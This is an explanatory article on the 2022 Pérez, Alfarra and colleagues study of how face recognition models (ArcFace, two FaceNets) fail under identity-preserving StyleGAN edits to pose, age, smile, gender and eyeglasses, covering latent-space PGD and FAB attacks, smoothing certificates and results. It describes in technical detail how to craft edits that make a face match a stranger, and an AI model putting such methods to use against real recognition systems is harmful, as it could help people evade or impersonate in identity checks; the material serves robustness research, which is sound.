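# The 2022 study of the semantic robustness of face recognition by Pérez, Alfarra, Thabet, Arbeláez and Ghanem

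## Face recognition and adversarial examples before the study (2014–2021)

Face recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. People use it to unlock phones, enter buildings and pass through airport security. Neural networks took over the central step in about 2014, and within a few years the best of them made fewer than two errors per thousand pairs of photographs on the field's standard test. They can still fail when a face changes very little. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for small changes in pose, age, smile, gender and eyeglasses that, in their judgement, preserve the person's identity but make the network match the face to somebody else. Their search draws on earlier work on face recognition and on inputs designed to mislead neural networks.

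### How a face recognition model works

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a face image into a list of numbers, the embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie far apart. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google for exactly this property. Their method compares three images at a time: an anchor $a$, a second image $p$ of the same person, and an image $n$ of someone else. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the network should satisfy

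$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

so that the stranger is farther away by a fixed margin. Triples that break the rule drive the training. The resulting network needed only 128 numbers per face and judged 99.63% of pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people that became the standard test.

The software then uses the embedding for verification or identification. In verification, it checks whether two images show the same person, and accepts the match if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. Raising the threshold admits more strangers but turns away fewer rightful users, so operators of real systems have to choose a balance. In identification, the software finds which person in the gallery, the stored set of known faces, a new image shows. The simplest method is to compare the new embedding with every stored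 one and return the closest match.

Identification and verification can fail separately. If a new pair of glasses shifts a woman's embedding so that it is slightly closer to her neighbour's gallery image than to her own, identification returns the neighbour. Verification against her own stored image may still succeed, because the distance to it may still be under the threshold. A larger gallery also makes identification harder, since each added face could be a wrong nearest match, but it does not affect verification, which compares only two images.

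Pérez and colleagues tested three public models. One was ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in *ArcFace* (2018). It is trained to sort images by person. Each person in the training set has a reference direction, and the network learns to align the embeddings of that person's images with it. Before scoring an image, the method adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between the image's embedding and the correct direction. To compensate, the network must group each person's embeddings more tightly. ArcFace embeddings have 512 numbers, and the best version reached 99.83% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Even without an attacker, accuracy fell to 95.45% on a harder set with the same people but more variation in age, and to 92.08% on another with more variation in pose.

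The other two models were versions of FaceNet, neither trained on Google's own images. One was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 images of 10,575 people. Yi, Lei and colleagues compiled it from the film database IMDb for *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) because no research team had released a large training set. The other was trained on VGGFace2. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes this set of 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, or about 363 images per person, against 47 in CASIA-WebFace. Cao and colleagues also sought a wide range of poses and ages, so one might expect the second FaceNet to recognize turned heads and older faces better.

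### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the classic case, the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, repeat the usual explanation that a network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount in the direction set by the sign of its weight, the effects add up. ArcFace takes images of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 values, so invisible changes to each value can change the score substantially.

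These attacks come in two designs. A fixed-budget attack tries to increase the network's error as much as possible without exceeding a set amount of change, $\epsilon$. The standard example, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the error and pulls the result back within the budget if the step went too far. It yields a success rate at the chosen budget. A minimum-change attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Fast adaptive boundary (FAB), introduced in 2020, works this way and yields a distance for each image. Pérez and colleagues later adapted both methods. Neither search is exhaustive, so an image may have an adversarial version even if the attack finds none.

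Pixel attacks require an attacker to edit the digital image after the camera has taken it, which a traveller at an airport gate usually cannot do. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues avoided this requirement by fooling face recognition models with patterned eyeglass frames that a person could wear. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that pixel attacks are less likely to arise naturally than a change of viewpoint or lighting. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, added that a limit on pixel change does not guarantee a realistic picture.

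### From pixels to semantic edits

A more general answer is to change what the image depicts. Researchers call this a semantic edit, meaning a change that a person would describe in words, such as added glasses or a turned head. Image generators made such edits easy to produce in bulk. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to separate generated images from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) StyleGAN, which Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2019, is a GAN that produces realistic faces. It makes each face from a latent code, a vector of 512 numbers in the version that Pérez and colleagues used. A small change to the code gives a slightly different face, and some directions of change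 correspond to traits people can name, such as age or smiling. An attacker can therefore search over latent codes instead of changing pixels directly.

Song and colleagues had already run a search of this kind with an older and simpler generator, which takes a class label along with the latent code. For example, they would generate a woman's face and adjust the code until a gender classifier labelled it "man". A penalty kept the code near its random starting point, and a second classifier checked that the image still matched its intended label. There was no original photograph to compare with, so five online workers judged each image, and the attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended label. Against a classifier that Song and colleagues had trained to withstand pixel attacks, their method succeeded 91.1% of the time on celebrity faces, compared with 20.5% for PGD.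 They warn that the two rates are not directly comparable, because PGD was restricted to small changes. The gap is still large enough to show that resistance to pixel changes does not necessarily extend to other kinds of change.

But the face experiment was about gender, not identity. Song and colleagues chose the task partly because online workers find it easy. They never had to ask workers whether two slightly different faces belonged to the same person, which is much harder for a stranger to judge.

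Qiu and colleagues attacked face verification. They took photographs of 1,280 celebrities and used an image editor to add or remove one of 17 attributes, mostly related to expression and hair colour. They then blended the original and edited versions so that a verification model would accept the result as a particular other person. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand, the attack succeeded almost every time. Images built against their own model also fooled two commercial services at the same false-acceptance rate, Face++ 67.69% of the time and AliYun 36.50%.

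When Qiu and colleagues blended only the attribute, moving gradually from "no glasses" to "glasses", their attack succeeded in 0.08% of cases against one of their models. It succeeded in 100% when they blended the image editor's internal feature maps, with a separate setting for every point. They conjecture that the second attack did better because it had a much larger space to search. If so, its success came almost entirely from fine adjustments to the feature maps rather than from the change a person would describe. This is a reason to be careful with the high success rates, and it makes the later design of Pérez and colleagues, which lets the attacker adjust only five numbers, a much stricter test of semantic robustness.

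Hamdi and Ghanem instead measured the range of conditions over which a network keeps giving the right answer. (Bernard Ghanem is also an author of the 2022 study.) They tested image classifiers on computer models of 100 everyday objects, rendered from varying camera angles. Starting from a given angle, their method grows a box of neighbouring angles within which the classifier stays reliable. The score is the average size of these boxes as a share of all the angles considered. ResNet50 scored 16.79% and InceptionV3 only 7.92%, although InceptionV3 was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. The exact ranking may have favoured ResNet50, because Hamdi and Ghanem selected their objects partly by how well a ResNet recognised them. They also varied only two angles. They grew boxes from a few starting points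 because a full map of eight such parameters, at 180 steps each, would need about $10^{18}$ images.

The most systematic evaluation of attacks on face recognition before 2022 was *FACESEC* (2021), by Tong, Chen and colleagues. It classified attacks by the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge of the system, the goal (to escape recognition or to pass for someone else), and whether one pattern had to work for a single image or a whole batch. When the attacker knew the full model, every attack on identification succeeded at least 94% of the time. When the attacker had partial knowledge, success depended heavily on which part they knew. Stickers on the cheeks and forehead fooled a FaceNet model 92% of the time when the attacker knew the network's design, but 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data. ArcFace models tended to hold up better than FaceNet. One eyeglass pattern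 shared by 20 faces worked in 62% of cases on FaceNet and 2% on the largest ArcFace network. These figures come from 100 test photographs, one per person. The glasses, stickers and masks carried computed colour patterns, so the framework did not cover what happens when someone puts on ordinary glasses or turns their head.

### Guarantees in place of attacks

All of these results share a limitation: a failed attack proves nothing, since a better one may succeed tomorrow. Randomized smoothing offers a way out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, add random noise to the input many times, and let the most frequent answer win. If the top answer has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, then no change to the input smaller than

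$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. $R$ is the certified radius. Suppose that the top class has probability 0.99, the runner-up 0.01, and the noise level is 0.5. The two probabilities correspond to 2.33 and −2.33 standard deviations, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it would shrink to about 0.13.

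The formula assumes the worst case, in which a classifier that is right on 99% of the noisy copies has all its errors beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the input. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the input must move about 1.16 (2.33 × 0.5) before half of its noisy copies are misclassified.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, not for the original network. It also depends on estimates of the two probabilities from random samples, so there is a small chance that it is wrong. Adding noise lowers accuracy as well. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify 37% of images at a radius of 1.0, with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 57%. That radius allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in a thousand pixels. A pair of glasses changes an image far more than that, so a certificate of this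 kind does not cover glasses. To cover semantic edits, the noise would have to be added to attributes such as pose and age, as Pérez and colleagues later did.

At the end of 2021, there was no standard test for comparing how well face recognition models withstood a smile or a turned head. The published figures measured gender classification errors, false acceptances at a threshold, a share of camera angles, and the success of patterned stickers, and they were not interchangeable. Pérez and colleagues wrote that there was "still no consensus regarding a methodology" for semantic robustness in face recognition, and proposed one.

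## How the study searches for edits that keep a face's identity (2022)

Five researchers designed the method. Juan C. Pérez, Motasem Alfarra and Bernard Ghanem worked at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Pérez was also affiliated with the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, as was Pablo Arbeláez, and Ali Thabet was at Reality Labs, a division of Meta. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2022. A second version appeared in June 2023 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference, under a shorter title: Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. It keeps the same method and main results but also acknowledges two limitations. The study covers only attacks that manipulate the input, and it uses only GANs, although diffusion models (a newer kind of image generator) could by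 then produce very realistic pictures. Pérez and colleagues explain that GANs have a better understood latent space and take less computation to run.

The search starts from a face that StyleGAN generated from a latent code $w$. The attack shifts the code a little, generates a new image, and succeeds if the face recognition model matches the new image to somebody else in the gallery. In the paper's illustration, an edited picture of Alice matches Becky better than it matches Alice. The gallery holds one image per person, and Alice's is the image the attack starts from. The unedited face would therefore match itself perfectly, so any failure is due to the edit.

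### Five directions in the latent space

The attack adds glasses or turns the head by shifting the face's latent code in a specific direction. The directions come from a method that Shen, Yang and colleagues introduced in *InterFaceGAN* (2020). They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and used a neural network, trained on labelled celebrity photographs, to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They dropped the rest because the scoring network makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a standard method for finding a flat boundary between two groups, to the latent codes of the remaining faces. The direction at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is the direction for that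 attribute. Moving a code along the age direction makes the face older or younger, depending on which way it moves.

StyleGAN has two latent spaces. It converts the random code into a second code, also of 512 numbers, and draws the image from that one. Pérez and colleagues search in the second space. Shen and colleagues found that almost all of the attribute directions there are at right angles to each other, so changing one attribute should leave the others alone. But when they made a face older in this space, it still tended to acquire glasses. They could weaken such links in the first space by subtracting from one direction the part that overlaps with another, but the directions in the second space hardly overlap, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that flat boundaries may not be very accurate there.

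This entanglement can affect the later ranking of attributes. If the attack makes a man older and the generator also adds glasses, the method will record the edit as a change of age, even if the glasses caused the model's error. Pérez and colleagues list the entanglement as a limitation in both versions but do not correct for it.

An edit along one of these directions may not preserve identity. Shen and colleagues used their own face recognition model to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher numbers mean less similar. In the second latent space, pose edits scored 0.46, gender 0.40, eyeglasses 0.37, age 0.28 and smile 0.21. They also noticed that moving a code too far from the boundary produces a face that no longer looks like the same person. The attack therefore needs a limit on how far it moves a code.

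### Budgets and the ellipsoid

Pérez and colleagues stack the five directions $v_1, \dots, v_5$ as the rows of a matrix $V$. An edit is then a list of five numbers, $\delta$, one per attribute, and the edited code is

$$w^\star = w + V^\top\delta = w + \delta_1 v_1 + \dots + \delta_5 v_5.$$

This shrinks the search from 512 dimensions to five.

Each attribute has a budget $\epsilon_i$, the largest change allowed in either direction: 0.5 for pose, 0.5 for age, 0.2 for gender, 0.8 for smile and 0.5 for eyeglasses. These are distances in the latent space, with no conversion to degrees of head rotation or years of age. Pérez and colleagues chose the values by looking through many generated faces and finding limits at which the pictures were still of high quality and "arguably" showed the same person. The budgets partly match the measurements by Shen and colleagues, in which smiling changed identity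 least, since smile has the largest budget. But pose had the largest effect in those measurements, and it has the same budget as age. The same five budgets apply to every face, regardless of the person's age.

If these limits were the only rule, the allowed edits would form a five-dimensional box. The corners of a box are a problem, because there every attribute is at its limit at once. A woman could become older, more masculine and more cheerful, turn her head and put on glasses, all to the maximum extent, and the method would still count her as the same person. Pérez and colleagues therefore also limit the total size of the edit:

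$$\|\delta\|_M = \sqrt{\delta^\top M\delta} = \sqrt{\frac{\delta_1^2}{\epsilon_1^2} + \dots + \frac{\delta_5^2}{\epsilon_5^2}} \le 1, \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}\left(\epsilon_1^{-2}, \dots, \epsilon_5^{-2}\right).$$

The study divides the change in each attribute by that attribute's budget. This puts the attributes on a common scale, so a change of 0.1 in gender counts as much as a change of 0.4 in smile.

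The edits that satisfy this rule form an ellipsoid, which is the study's identity-preserving region. An edit to a single attribute should be able to go up to that attribute's budget but not beyond it, so the surface has to pass through ten points, two for each attribute. Infinitely many ellipsoids do, but the tilted ones extend past the limits elsewhere. Pérez and colleagues pick the ellipsoid with the smallest volume, which is the untilted one, with $M$ as above. It fills only about 16% of the box. An edit that uses the same fraction of all five budgets can reach about 45% of each.

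An edit with 0.4 of pose and 0.4 of eyeglasses lies outside the allowed region, even though each number is below its limit of 0.5. Each is 80% of its limit, so the total size is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$, above the maximum of 1. The nearest allowed edit has about 0.354 of each.

### The attack with a fixed budget

The first attack adapts projected gradient descent (PGD). Write $F(w)$ for the whole chain in which StyleGAN draws a face from $w$ and the face recognition model assigns a probability to each person in the gallery. If $y$ is the right person and $L$ measures how wrong the answer is, the attack tries to solve

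$$\max_\delta\; L\left(F(w + V^\top\delta),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_M \le 1.$$

It does so in small steps,

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^k + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta L\left(F(w + V^\top\delta^k),\, y\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_\delta L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\Pi$ moves an edit that has left the ellipsoid to the nearest point inside it. Computing the gradient requires full access to both the generator and the face recognition model. Each attack takes ten steps from each of ten random starting points, which Pérez and colleagues draw evenly from the ellipsoid.

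The usual version for pixels, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack, uses only the sign of the gradient and typically limits every pixel separately. Returning to the allowed region is then trivial, because the attack can cut each pixel value back to its own limit. An ellipsoid is harder, since how far one attribute may go depends on the other four. The nearest allowed edit $\delta^\star$ satisfies

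$$(I + \lambda M)\,\delta^\star = \delta, \qquad \text{or, for each attribute,} \qquad \delta^\star_i = \frac{\delta_i}{1 + \lambda/\epsilon_i^2},$$

with a single unknown number $\lambda$. (The equation as printed in the paper has $\delta^\star$ on both sides. This must be a slip, because it would leave a nonzero edit unchanged only if $\lambda$ were zero. The right-hand side should be the original point $\delta$, and the formulas around it are consistent with that.) The correct $\lambda$ is the one that puts $\delta^\star$ exactly on the surface, which makes it the root of

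$$h(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\epsilon_i\,\delta_i}{\epsilon_i^2 + \lambda}\right)^2 - 1.$$

For an edit outside the ellipsoid, $h$ is positive at $\lambda = 0$ and falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows. Bisection finds the root by taking an interval in which $h$ changes sign, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that still contains the sign change, and repeating. In the example with pose and glasses, $\lambda$ is about 0.033. Because $M$ is diagonal, each step needs only a few sums.

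Moving an edit to the nearest point within the budget can shrink some attributes more than others. Pose and glasses shrink equally because their budgets are equal. But an edit with 0.2 of gender and 0.8 of smile, which puts both at their limits, moves to about 0.08 and 0.73. This cuts gender by 60% and smile by less than 10%, whereas scaling the edit down would leave about 0.14 and 0.57. This happens because the method measures "nearest" in ordinary latent distance, and a small reduction in gender frees a lot of the total budget. Given enough steps, this should not affect where the search settles, but the search takes only ten, so the attack may underuse gender for reasons unrelated to the face recognition model.

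### The attack that minimises the change

The second attack adapts fast adaptive boundary (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) to find the smallest change that produces an error. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the right answer and a wrong one as flat, and finds the points on it nearest to the current position and to the original input. The next position is a weighted mix of these two points. The pull towards the original helps keep the change small, because an attack aimed only at crossing the boundary tends to travel further than necessary. Once FAB has found an error, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches again for a closer crossing. Croce and Hein point out that a single run gives a distance for each image, which is enough to calculate robust accuracy at every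 budget, while PGD needs a new run for each.

Croce and Hein measured distance in pixels. Pérez and colleagues replace their measure with $\|\delta\|_M$ throughout, including in the steps that look for the nearest point on a boundary. If $d$ is the gap in score between the right person and a rival, and $q$ is the gradient of that gap with respect to $\delta$, the estimated distance to the boundary becomes

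$$\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{q^\top M^{-1} q}} = \frac{|d|}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 q_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_5^2 q_5^2}}.$$

The boundary is therefore closer along an attribute with a larger budget. If the model's scores respond equally strongly to a unit of smile and a unit of gender, the distance FAB computes to the boundary along smile is a quarter of the distance along gender.

The standard version of FAB compares the boundaries with all wrong answers at every step and moves toward the closest, which requires a gradient for every possible answer. Croce and Hein considered this inefficient for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the main gallery here has 100,000 people. Pérez and colleagues instead use the targeted version, which considers one wrong person, or rival, at a time and computes only the gradient of the gap between the right person's score and the rival's. In Croce and Hein's design, the rivals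 are the people to whom the model gives the highest scores after the right one, and the attack still succeeds if the model picks a different wrong person. Pérez and colleagues use ten rivals, ten steps and ten restarts. This can miss a closer boundary that belongs to someone outside the ten, in which case FAB overestimates how much change the model can withstand.

FAB does not restrict its edits to the ellipsoid. It can make an edit as large as needed to change the model's answer. An edit of size 3 may well show a different person, in which case the model is right to change its answer. The study counts only edits of size 1 or less as failures. PGD stays inside the ellipsoid by construction and gives the robust accuracy, which is the share of faces for which it finds no edit that changes the model's answer.

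### Ranking the attributes

An attack that succeeds leaves behind five numbers, and Pérez and colleagues use them to ask which attributes a model is most sensitive to. Changes in different attributes are not directly comparable, so they convert each one into a normalised energy,

$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{\epsilon_i^2\,\|\delta\|_M}.$$

For an edit of total size 1, the five energies add up to 1 and can be read as shares. An edit with 0.3 of pose and 0.4 of eyeglasses has exactly that size, and it gives 0.36 to pose and 0.64 to glasses. These shares serve as weighted votes. The attribute with the most votes over all successful edits takes first place, the procedure repeats with the remaining four, and so on until the ranking is complete. (As printed, the formula divides by the size and not by its square, so the votes of an edit add up to its size. This hardly matters for edits near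 the surface of the ellipsoid. With FAB, it gives the most weight to the largest edits, which are the least likely to preserve identity.)

Pérez and colleagues use two statistical tests to avoid reading too much into small differences. Before choosing each winner, they run Friedman's test, which ranks the remaining attributes by energy within each edit and checks whether some rank ahead of others more consistently than chance would explain. After completing the ranking, they compare each attribute with the next one down using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference in energy between the two attributes for each edit, orders the differences by magnitude, and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance out. Five attributes give four such comparisons, each with its own p-value, so a ranking can be well supported for the top attributes but uncertain for the bottom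 ones.

The ranking depends on the budgets, and the tests cannot show whether those were right. If Pérez and colleagues had allowed 0.4 of gender instead of 0.2, the same change in gender would have counted for a quarter as much energy, although the attack could also have changed gender more. The ranking is also based only on successful attacks, so it leaves out the faces on which the model held up.

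They also interpret a high rank differently for each attack. With PGD, they take it to mean that the model is disproportionately sensitive to small changes in the attribute. With FAB, whose edits may turn the person into someone else, they take it to mean that the model relies on the attribute to tell people apart. As a cruder check on both, they rerun each attack, letting it change only one attribute at a time.

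### Certificates for semantic edits

The study also computes robustness guarantees by randomized smoothing, adding the noise to the attributes. The mathematics comes from two 2021 papers whose authors include Alfarra and Ghanem.

In *DeformRS*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) added the noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of to the pixels. To protect a classifier against rotation, for instance, they rotate the image by many random angles and average the classifier's outputs. The resulting guarantee covers a range of angles. They certified that 39% of ImageNet pictures keep their correct label under every rotation of up to 10 degrees either way. The same method applies to faces if the five attribute numbers replace the angle and StyleGAN does the transforming.

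In the other paper, *ANCER* (2021), Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues changed the shape of the noise. Standard smoothing adds equal noise in all directions and certifies a ball. They argued that the ball cannot extend past the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, even if the classifier is safe much farther out in every other direction. They proved that unequal noise certifies an ellipsoid, which can stretch along the safe directions.

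Pérez and colleagues combine the two. Their semantically smoothed classifier is

$$g(w, p) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)}\left[F\left(w + V^\top(p + z)\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is an edit that the face already has (zero for the original image), $z$ is a random edit from a bell curve, and $\Sigma$ sets how much noise each attribute receives. In effect, the classifier generates many random variants of a face, a little older or younger, with more or less of a smile, and averages the model's answers over them. Proposition 1 says how far this averaged answer can be trusted. If the top person has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then the top person stays the same under every further edit $\delta$ for which

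$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side comes from Cohen and colleagues. The left-hand side measures the edit in units of the noise, so an attribute that received more noise gets a wider guarantee. The proof applies Eiras and colleagues' result on unequal noise to the kind of smoothing that Alfarra and colleagues had defined. It would hold for any matrix $V$, so it does not depend on whether StyleGAN's directions are good.

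Pérez and colleagues try two kinds of noise. One has the same variance for every attribute, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, and gives a ball with a certified radius. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.32, which is more than the budget for gender but less than half the budget for smile. A ball covering the entire identity-preserving region would need a radius of at least 0.8, and most of the ball would lie outside the region, where a change of answer may be correct.

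The other kind of noise uses $\Sigma = M^{-1}$, so the typical amount of noise in each attribute equals its budget, and the certified ellipsoid has the same shape as the identity-preserving region. The same two probabilities would certify edits of total size up to 1.28, which more than covers the region. The certificate just covers the region when the top probability is about 0.84 and the runner-up takes all the rest. In the experiments, Pérez and colleagues also scale this noise up and down and keep the best certificate.

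An ellipsoid has no single radius, so to compare it with the ball, Pérez et al. follow Eiras et al. and report a proxy radius, the radius of a ball with the same volume. The identity-preserving region has a proxy radius of about 0.46. A ball of that size covers a different set of edits, however. It includes gender changes more than twice as large as the study allows, but leaves out the broader smiles.

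Pérez and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling. For each face, they used 100 random variants to find the person the recognition system picked most often, and another 10,000 to estimate how often it picked that person, with a 0.1% risk of an invalid certificate. Because StyleGAN had to generate a new picture for each variant, which took a lot of computation, they certified 500 faces, a tenth of the number they attacked.

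## What the study found and how strong the evidence is (2022–2023)

Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces for the gallery, one image per person, and attacked 5,000 of them with ten steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points. ArcFace still recognised 84.9% of the attacked faces, the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace 76.9%, and the FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 71.0%. For the remaining 753, 1,154 and 1,449 people, the attack found an edit within the budget that made the model match the face to a stranger.

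The differences between the models are too large to be due to chance. With 5,000 faces the standard error is a little over half a percentage point, and the results hardly changed when Pérez and colleagues varied the number of faces attacked from 1,000 to 20,000. Surprisingly, the FaceNet trained on VGGFace2, the larger and more varied set, did worse than the other FaceNet, even when the attack could change only pose or only age. Two networks are not enough to tell whether the training data caused this.

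All three figures are upper limits, because PGD can miss an edit that would have worked. Pérez and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the number of steps and starting points in the search on ArcFace. With one step from one starting point, its robust accuracy was 99.2%. Twenty steps from one starting point lowered it to 93.5%, and one step from each of twenty starting points lowered it to 93.2%. In the same test, doubling both settings from ten to twenty lowered it only from 84.5% to 83.0%. The true figure is probably somewhat below 83%, and Pérez and colleagues suspect that better tuning would find more errors.

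### Which attributes cause the errors

Eyeglasses ranked first among the attributes for all three models, by a statistically clear margin. Pose and age came next, with pose ahead for ArcFace and age ahead for both FaceNets. Smile and gender came last. The order of the bottom three attributes is uncertain for the FaceNets because neither comparison among them was statistically significant.

The cruder check, in which PGD may change only one attribute, produced similar results. The table shows the percentage of faces that each model still recognised.

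| The attack may change | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses only | 95.6 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Age only | 98.9 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Pose only | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Smile only | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gender only | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| All five | 84.9 | 76.9 | 71.0 |

For ArcFace, the failure rates for single attributes add up to 6.2%, against 15.1% when the attack could combine them. At least 59% of ArcFace's failures therefore needed a combination of edits, even if no face was counted under two attributes. For the FaceNets, the single-attribute rates add up to 17.8% and 24.3%, close to the totals of 23.1% and 29.0%, and glasses alone produced almost half as many failures as all five attributes together. Testing one attribute at a time would have caught a good part of the FaceNets' weakness but missed most of ArcFace's.

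Part of the effect of glasses may come from how StyleGAN generates them. Age can change gradually, but a face either has glasses or doesn't, so a small step in the latent space can add or remove them. The attack's budget limits the size of that step, not the visible change. If a face is already close to the point where glasses appear or disappear, the attack needs very little of its budget to change the picture a lot.

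Pérez and colleagues call the low rank of smile and gender "a pleasant finding" and write that they found no evidence that constrained changes in either can fool the models. But their own table shows that such changes occasionally did. Out of 5,000 faces, changing only gender fooled the CASIA-WebFace model on about 35 and the VGGFace2 model on about 65, and changing only the smile fooled them on about 40 and 70.

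Gender may rank low because the models tolerate changes to it, or because the attack was hardly allowed to change it. Its budget is 0.2, while the others are between 0.5 and 0.8. Pérez and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with equal budgets, but some of their FAB results help distinguish the two explanations. They ran FAB on one attribute at a time and recorded the average change needed to cause an error, in multiples of that attribute's budget. For gender this was 28.9 with ArcFace, 13.0 with the CASIA-WebFace model and 10.8 with the VGGFace2 model, compared with 3.0 to 5.5 for every other attribute.

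Multiplying these figures by the budgets turns them back into latent distances, and most of the contrast disappears for the two FaceNets. Gender needs a change of about 2.6 in one and 2.2 in the other, similar to age, smile and glasses, which all fall between 2.1 and 2.7. For these models, gender's low rank seems to come mostly from its small budget. For ArcFace, however, gender still needs a distance of about 5.8, while the next highest attribute, smile, needs 3.4. These comparisons are rough, because Pérez and colleagues found that gender edits of this size gave unreliable pictures. The result for smile is firmer, since smile had the largest budget and still caused few errors.

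### Larger galleries and different budgets

Robust accuracy depends heavily on how many people the model has to tell apart. When Pérez and colleagues kept the same 5,000 attacked faces but enlarged the gallery from 5,000 people to a million, robust accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70% (their rounded figures for the three models together). If the decline is even, accuracy falls six or seven percentage points each time the gallery grows tenfold. They conclude that the problem may range from "negligible to problematic", depending on where an operator uses the model.

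Some decline is inevitable in a larger gallery, but in this gallery, every generated face also counts as a separate person. Among a million faces from one generator, some are bound to look very alike, and confusing those is a less serious error than confusing two people whom anyone could tell apart.

The results also depend on the budget, which Pérez and colleagues had set by eye, so they reran PGD with total budgets from a quarter to eight times the original.

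| Total budget | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 98.3 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Original | 84.9 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Eight times | 4.1 | 12.6 | 7.3 |

The top row, at a quarter of the full budget, is arguably the best evidence in the study. The allowed region there has about a thousandth of its original volume, yet PGD still fooled ArcFace on about 85 faces, the CASIA-WebFace model on about 230 and the VGGFace2 model on about 335. These failures are much harder to dismiss than those at the full budget, where some edits may turn the face into somebody else's, in which case the model did nothing wrong.

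ArcFace drops from first place to last when the budget is eight times as large. This is weak evidence about robustness, because edits that large may well produce a different person's face.

### Why PGD and FAB disagree

FAB caused an error on all 5,000 faces for every model, but its edits were large. They averaged 3.17 times the total budget for ArcFace, 2.68 times for the CASIA-WebFace model and 2.44 times for the VGGFace2 model. Only 3, 10 and 13 of the edits, respectively, were small enough to lie inside the identity-preserving region.

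Measured with FAB alone, ArcFace's robust accuracy would be 99.94%. But PGD found successful edits inside the same region for 753 faces, and FAB failed to find one for at least 750 of them. FAB also failed on most of the faces for which PGD succeeded with a quarter of the budget.

The two results are compatible because FAB can overestimate the smallest change that causes an error but cannot underestimate it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains that the distance returned by an attack of this type is an upper bound on the true smallest change, since an error exists at that distance but there may be a closer one. Croce and Hein had warned that such attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the smallest change, and with it the robustness of the network. The averages of 3.17, 2.68 and 2.44 are therefore too high, and they do not show that ArcFace typically withstands three times the budget.

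Pérez and colleagues also found signs that their version of FAB searched poorly. With one restart and one rival per face, the average edit against ArcFace was 22.1 times the budget. It fell to 3.2 times with ten of each and 2.6 times with twenty of each, so it was still falling at the largest setting they tried. Steps after the fifth made almost no difference. The researchers took this to mean that the individual steps were "sub-optimal", and suggested redesigning FAB for face recognition.

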